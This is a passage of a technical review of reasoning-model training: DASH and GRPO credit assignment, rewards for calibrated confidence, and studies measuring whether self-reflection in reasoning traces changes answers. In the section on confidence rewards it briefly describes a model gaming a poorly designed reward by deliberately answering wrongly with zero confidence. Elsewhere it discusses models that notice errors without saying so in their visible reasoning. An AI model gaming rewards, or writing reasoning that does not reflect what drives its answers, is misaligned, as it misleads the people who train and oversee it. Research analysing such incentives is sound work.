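Unlike GRPO, DASH discourages the departure from the right answer even in a successful trace.

If the trace had ended on the wrong candidate instead, its advantage would normally be negative, and the opening that found the right answer would get −0.1 instead of GRPO's −1. Lee and colleagues say DASH reinforces the reasoning that found the right answer in a drifting trace. By their formula, it does so only if the model had stated another candidate before the right answer, or if the partial reward lifts the trace above its group's average.

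The partial reward can do this when every rollout fails. Suppose four rollouts fail, one because it drifted from the right answer and the others because they never found it. GRPO would ordinarily learn nothing from this group. However small δ is, the partial reward gives the drifting trace an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success would get, and gives the others −0.58. This mildly reinforces the drifting trace's opening. The segment that abandoned the right answer gets a penalty of at least 1.73, three times the starting penalty for a wrong segment in the other failures.

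### Could the reset reward oscillation?

A model that keeps confirming a right answer earns less each time, but if it switches to a wrong answer and then returns to the right one, it earns full credit again. This appears to reward the model for switching back and forth.

DASH offers the same protection as SCoRe. It gives each segment only its own credit, so the tokens that switched away from the right answer always get a negative multiple.

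Even with pooled credit, a detour would not raise the total reward if the segments were equally long. In the most accurate run, leaving and returning would add −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is worse than a confirmation with zero reward. With the standard settings, the penalty averages 2.33 over a segment, so the detour would add −2.33 + 1 = −1.33. The detour would add zero only with full positive credit and no growing penalty.

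This second safeguard would be weaker if the segments had unequal lengths. DASH applies credit to each token, so in the most accurate run, a wrong segment of 20 tokens and a return of 400 tokens would total −20 + 200 = +180. But because the credit is separate, the reset still gives the model no direct incentive to spoil an answer.

Lee and colleagues report what share of changes went from wrong to right. The number of changes per trace would be a better check, because oscillation would raise it.

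### What DASH changed

The main comparison is with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation or the response length. Lee and colleagues added DASH to it and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two other sets of mathematics problems.

| | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 58.13% | 59.45% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 50.3% | 47.5% |
| Abandonment markers per trace | 1.80 | 1.07 |
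| Hedging markers per 100 tokens | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Contradiction markers per trace | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Abandonment fell by 41% and hedging by 14%, but contradictions rose by 13%. Average trace length hardly changed. Accuracy on the three tests other than AIME 2025 rose by an average of 2.7 points.

The fall on AIME 2025 conflicts with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that DASH achieves the best accuracy on that benchmark, where they consider drift most common. Their conclusion matches the results in an earlier version of the paper, where DASH added to plain GRPO scored 50.8%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO alone and 50.3% for Dr. GRPO. In the current version, DASH with plain GRPO scores 47.2%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so 2.8 points is less than one problem's worth of accuracy, and neither the earlier lead nor the later loss is strong evidence.

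Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using plain GRPO.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full DASH | 57.5% |
| Without reduced credit for repeated confirmation | 56.8% |
| Without separate treatment of the opening | 56.7% |
| Without the growing penalty | 55.3% |
| Without the partial reward for drift | 54.6% |

The partial reward matters most, perhaps because it lets the model learn from groups in which every rollout fails. The growing penalty matters second most, although the most accurate run didn't use it. This penalty may offset a bias in plain GRPO, which penalizes each token less in long failed rollouts. Dr. GRPO already corrects that bias.

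### What counting keywords can show

The marker counts come from fixed lists of words and phrases. "Wait", "hmm" and "not sure" count as hedging, "alternatively" and "dead end" as abandonment, and "which is impossible" and "can't be right" as contradiction. These counts are easy to compute and can show that training changed how a model writes.

Hedge counts can't show whether a doubt was justified. Hedging density was about 0.5 per 100 tokens in both correct and incorrect traces, so a 14% drop is hardly evidence of better reasoning. Abandonment is more informative. Lee and colleagues found it over four times as common in incorrect traces, and it was generally still more common in them when compared with correct traces of similar length.

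They interpret the extra contradictions as useful self-monitoring, and say that contradictions and accuracy rose together on three of the four tests. AIME 2025 is a counterexample, since contradictions rose there while accuracy fell. In the earlier version's breakdown of that test, contradictions were more common than under GRPO in both correct traces (up from 0.47 to 0.92 per trace) and incorrect ones (up from 2.86 to 3.54). The model may have detected more inconsistencies, or it may just have written the phrases more often.

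Training can also change a model's vocabulary. A model that replaces "wait" with "let me verify" would score lower on the hedging list even if it were no less uncertain. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) notes that a fixed list can miss a model's own phrasing, and builds a separate dictionary for each model from its traces.

Running the model again gives more direct evidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cuts a trace before a step, samples several continuations, and takes the share that agree with the original step as the model's confidence in it. This could reveal where the model is unsure but doesn't hedge, or hedges without being unsure. The sampling takes enough compute that the method checks at most 20 steps per trace.

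### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to leave the words alone and reward the model for an accurate probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model ends its response with an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

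$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

A model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.64 on average by stating 80% confidence, and 0.60 by stating 100%.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. Such a mistake would earn credit for accurate doubt, rather than for a later correction. Adding the correctness reward removes this incentive when the penalty is the Brier score, but not when it is the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. Under the logarithmic score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.07 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*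 (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, questions that require combining facts from several texts. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a plain correctness reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the plain reward and 0.40 before training. On those datasets, the model also often gave rival answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

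A model can have a small gap without giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always wrote "62.1%" would have no gap and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, only a little better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar weakness in this and other methods, whose stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. It attributes this partly to having the model write its confidence as text, and trains a direct readout instead.

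The reward reduced the gap more than writing about doubt did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, the gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on calibration had a gap of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

### Confidence before the end of the trace

A probability stated at the end of a trace doesn't show where the reasoning became doubtful. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state two probabilities, one before it starts thinking and one after it answers. It trains the first to match the model's success rate over several rollouts of the problem, and the second to match whether that particular answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence the model states in its reasoning as well as its confidence in the answer.

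Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a special marker whenever it became unsure of a fact, so that another program could look the fact up. The reward depends on the answer and on whether the marker appears:

| Answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If the marker doesn't affect the answer, a model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 3.5p with the marker and 7p − 2 without it. It should therefore write the marker when p is below 57%. Deliberately spoiling an answer never increases the expected reward, because a right answer without the marker gets the highest reward.

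Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain probably came from learning the format, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

The first marker appeared at many points in the responses, so the model had not simply learned to add it at the end. But the reward is the same wherever the marker appears, whether in the opening sentence or at the faulty step, so the training gives the model little incentive to mark precisely where it is uncertain.

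## Reflection that leaves the answer unchanged

After many hedges and checks, the model keeps the answer it already had. Such a check may still have been worth making, because it could have found an error. Reflection is cosmetic when it would have left the answer unchanged even if the answer had been wrong.

Counting unchanged answers does not distinguish checks that correct errors from checks that don't. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 95 of 100 traces, and it then checks every answer. If the check corrects four of the five errors and changes no correct answers, accuracy rises to 99% and 96 answers stay unchanged. A check that catches nothing leaves all 100 unchanged, which is a similar count even though the first check corrected 80% of the wrong answers.

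Researchers can learn more by intervening in the trace:

- They can cut the trace after a candidate answer and make the model answer at once. If the answer is the same as in the full trace, the later text did not change it. This does not show whether the later text was a useful confirmation or cosmetic.
- They can insert an error and let the model continue. A working check should catch it.
- They can alter the check itself and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer moves.

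### How often reflection changes an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of reflections. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line containing a candidate answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of 426 markings correct. The text between two successive candidate answers counted as one reflection.

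Over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and in most cases under 2% corrected a wrong one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is. A trace that states the right answer six times adds five confirmatory reflections to the count, while a successful correction usually adds one. The marking model also counted a line as an answer if the answer followed from it in trivial steps, so some "reflections" may be only the last line of arithmetic.

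The change in accuracy is a better guide to how much reflection helps. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% for full traces. Continuing therefore corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong answers. This figure is approximate because the program that detected candidate answers could stop the model in the wrong place.

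The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four models when checks of intermediate results are included. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace, and their share was highest on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME. Of the steps that rechecked an earlier result, 85% to 95% confirmed it.

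### Reflection as training material

If reflection changes so few answers, it is unclear why models trained on reflective traces do better. Kang and colleagues took successful traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets from them, cutting every trace at the first candidate answer for the first set, at the second for the second set, and so on. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to imitate each one.

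Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces expose a model to several ways of solving each problem. Reflection that does little to improve the answer in its own trace may therefore still be useful as training data.

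Training on examples of successful correction did not teach models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that changed a wrong answer to a right one, from 0% to 100%. In the trained models, the chance that a right candidate answer would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% and showed no upward trend as that share increased.

Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy mainly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training and found that first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3. However, better first answers leave fewer errors to correct, so the models could have become somewhat better at correcting errors even though reflection's contribution barely changed.

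### Catching an inserted error

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces and let the models continue. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its traces) openly corrected the mistake in under 6% of school word problems. But in 55% to 78% of cases, they reasoned to a wrong conclusion and then gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of the word problems and 81.9% of harder competition problems.

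The visible text doesn't reliably show whether a model has noticed an error. A model can write "let me check" without finding anything, and it can also notice an error that it never mentions.

Models may also catch inserted errors much more easily than their own. A model that notices an inserted 3 + 4 = 6 may still miss a plausible mistake in its own method. On the same word problems without an inserted mistake, the four models seldom reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning. When they did, judging by the published shares, they still gave the right final answer only 5% to 11% of the time.

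Task difficulty matters too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model, altered one step in each, cut the trace there, and made the model continue.

| Test | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
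| MMLU, knowledge questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model hardly depended on its written steps, so a written check of them would have had little effect. A useful check would have made the most difference on the hard problems, where the steps mattered, but the model often missed the error there.

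The last column is reliable, but the split between ignoring an error and openly correcting it is unreliable because it depends on the labelling instructions. Jia and Mu used another model to label the continuations. Among those that avoided a wrong answer, the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across different instructions. Two human annotators found that, under the standard instructions, the model counted too many self-corrections.

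### Which steps the answer depends on

A test by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, comes closest to separating useful confirmation from cosmetic reflection. It measures the model's confidence in its final answer when it has to answer right after a given step, then slightly changes the numbers in that step and measures again. The test does this once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered. If N is the difference in confidence with the earlier steps intact and S is the difference with them altered, the "True-Thinking Score" is

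$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

Suppose a model has worked out that 37 × 48 = 1776 and then checks the result by another method. Its confidence in 1776 might be:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The check gets a fairly good score of 0.305 because the second row shows that it could have corrected the answer. Judged by the first row alone, it would look pointless. If the check were cosmetic, both differences would be close to zero.

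On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative, but the shares don't measure how much reflection is cosmetic. Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations, not reflection, and the test makes the model answer straight after the step, so a step that becomes important only later can score close to zero.

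Some self-checks were among the low-scoring steps. In one experiment, the earlier steps contained errors and the model's check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, which made the model rely more on the check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases.

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before and after the point where gpt-oss-20b settled on its answer to AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text clearly mattered less, but the model still changed its answer in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were altered, so a check that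 came out differently might also have changed its answer.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests how a sentence affects the rest of the trace by replacing it with a resampled one and measuring how often later sentences still appear. A check could have such an effect by leading the model to try another method, even if the model's confidence in the answer barely changed at the time.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning after a researcher forces them to stop by inserting the end-of-thinking marker. The extra reasoning was longer when the stop had saved more tokens. A test that lets the model write freely after the stop may therefore underestimate the value of the removed text. Scalena and colleagues reduced this risk by writing the start of the answer for the model.

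### Reflection when the model already knows

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On knowledge questions, a probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of the trace, long before the text revealed it. On harder science questions, the answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same rate.

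In 215 of 522 traces on the knowledge questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. About 2.0 in every 100 steps in these traces were backtracks, reconsiderations or sudden realisations, compared with 4.5 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty. The difference gives that conclusion some support, but it does not support their stronger claim that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. They also found no consistent link between when the model's belief shifted and when it wrote about reconsidering.

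### Self-affirmation and the word "wait"

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that merely affirm earlier text, usually after a correct step. They found that training models to write less did not reliably remove these reflections. A model trained with a mild preference for short answers still wrote longer responses than the original model on 6% of MATH-500 problems, often because it affirmed its work more.

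Models typically gave the first word of these reflections a lower probability than the first word of other kinds. When the researchers sampled again from the same point, the model often continued with the solution instead. They therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low. This shortened the responses of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's wrong responses contained twice as many "thinking tokens", such as "wait" and "however", as its right ones. Harder problems could explain that difference, so they also penalised eight of these words during generation. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

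One "wait" also makes others more likely. When Ding, Chen and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that originally had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. In the responses where "wait" occurred most often, the model gave it an average probability of 0.88. The model may be uncertain about writing the first "wait" but very likely to repeat it. That would reconcile this high probability with the finding by Liu, Shen and colleagues that self-affirmation begins with an uncertain word, since they left out repetitive endings because repetition makes the word more likely each time.

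A model can still check its work when a word is blocked, since it can begin a check in other ways. These experiments show that models can do without much of the usual wording, and probably without some of the checks that follow it.

### Where cosmetic reflection comes from

A terminal reward does not, on average, make idle text more or less likely, so the text must have another source. The best evidence is for imitation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote "wait", "Aha" and promises to verify its work. One response included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models trained to imitate traces with more reflection went on to write thousands of extra tokens of it.

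Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

Reinforcement learning could increase checking because checks sometimes correct an answer. Suppose a check fixes one answer in 50 and never spoils one. It raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, so a terminal reward makes checking more common, and that reward does not penalize the other 49 checks, which change nothing. If the model cannot distinguish the answers that need checking from the rest, it gets the highest success rate by checking them all. Most of these checks only confirm the answer, but the practice of checking still improves accuracy. GRPO also leaves existing behavior in place once every rollout on an easy problem succeeds, which would be consistent with the surprising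 amount of reflection on such problems.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found no such growth. In more than a million traces from models they trained with GRPO, only about 6.3% contained a change of strategy. The share did not rise with training, and the changes seldom helped. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters and trained for at most 1,000 steps. A change of strategy is also rarer than a simple check.

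Length normalisation is a plausible source of idle text in failing traces. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed it in Dr. GRPO, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not suffer. But length normalisation favours shorter traces when the answer is correct, so it does not directly explain why models keep confirming answers that are already right.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model, first with a formula that weights tokens equally and later with one that averages within each response, as the original GRPO does. The report credits the switch with preventing uncontrolled growth in length, the opposite of what one would expect from the normalisation account. But the developers also removed the penalty on drift and restarted from a model trained on selected traces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

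Rewards for the appearance of reasoning are a third possible source. The process reward model that scored general remarks above actual solutions shows that rewarding individual steps can encourage empty text. *Ring-Zero* reports a similar effect from a format reward, one version of which made responses much longer without improving the reward. Neither case involved a reward specifically for reflection. Such rewards also cannot explain R1-Zero's reflections, because its training rewarded only the answer and the use of tags.

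### The cost of removing it

Any discount discourages cosmetic text, but it can also remove useful checks. Suppose a 500-token check raises the chance of a right answer from 95% to 97%. With γ = 0.9999, the expected reward for checking is 0.951 × 0.97 = 0.92, less than the 0.95 for stopping, so training would remove the check. With γ = 0.99999, the expected reward for checking is 0.965, so training would keep it, at least where GRPO does not magnify the discount.

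Fixed position weights would not remove idle reflection, but weights can also depend on the word and the rollout, as in DuP-PO (Ding, Chen and colleagues). For each problem, the trainer samples some rollouts normally and others with the thinking tokens blocked, so training includes successes with and without them. It then rescales the advantage of those tokens. Responses became 6% to 20% shorter and accuracy improved. Because the method targets a list of words, the model might stop using those words but continue the idle reflection in other words.

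Several experiments indicate roughly how much text can be removed before accuracy drops. All except DuP-PO intervene while the model is answering, without changing its training.

| Method | Study | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first candidate answer | Kang and colleagues | 29.9% | −3.8 points |
| Stop at the first or third, depending on the problem | Kang and colleagues | 24.5% | −2.9 points |
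| Stop when a probe finds that the answer has settled | Scalena and colleagues | 26% | Keeps 98% of full accuracy on MATH-500 |
| Skip rechecks of kinds that rarely helped before | Long and colleagues | Up to 20.3% | About the same |
| Block "wait" when it is unlikely | Liu, Shen and colleagues | 8.4–18.7% | About the same |
| DuP-PO | Ding, Chen and colleagues | 6–20% | Higher |

Training on shortened traces is another option. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the result. The model's responses to competition problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although they report 66%.

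S-GRPO, which gives the largest reward for the first correct exit, has the best results of the timing schemes, since it made traces much shorter and still raised average accuracy. One possible reason it does better than cutting short the traces of an already trained model is that, during training, the model can learn to check its work before its first answer instead of after it. DASH, which gives a smaller reward for each repeated confirmation, hardly changed the average trace length.

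Cutting reflection short saves fewer tokens and loses more accuracy on harder problems. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 49.4% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost 3.0 points of accuracy. On the harder AIME 2025, it used 23.2% fewer tokens and lost 5.8 points. Letting the model continue to a third candidate answer on some problems reduced the loss to 1.4 points on MATH-500, but only to 5.0 on AIME 2025.
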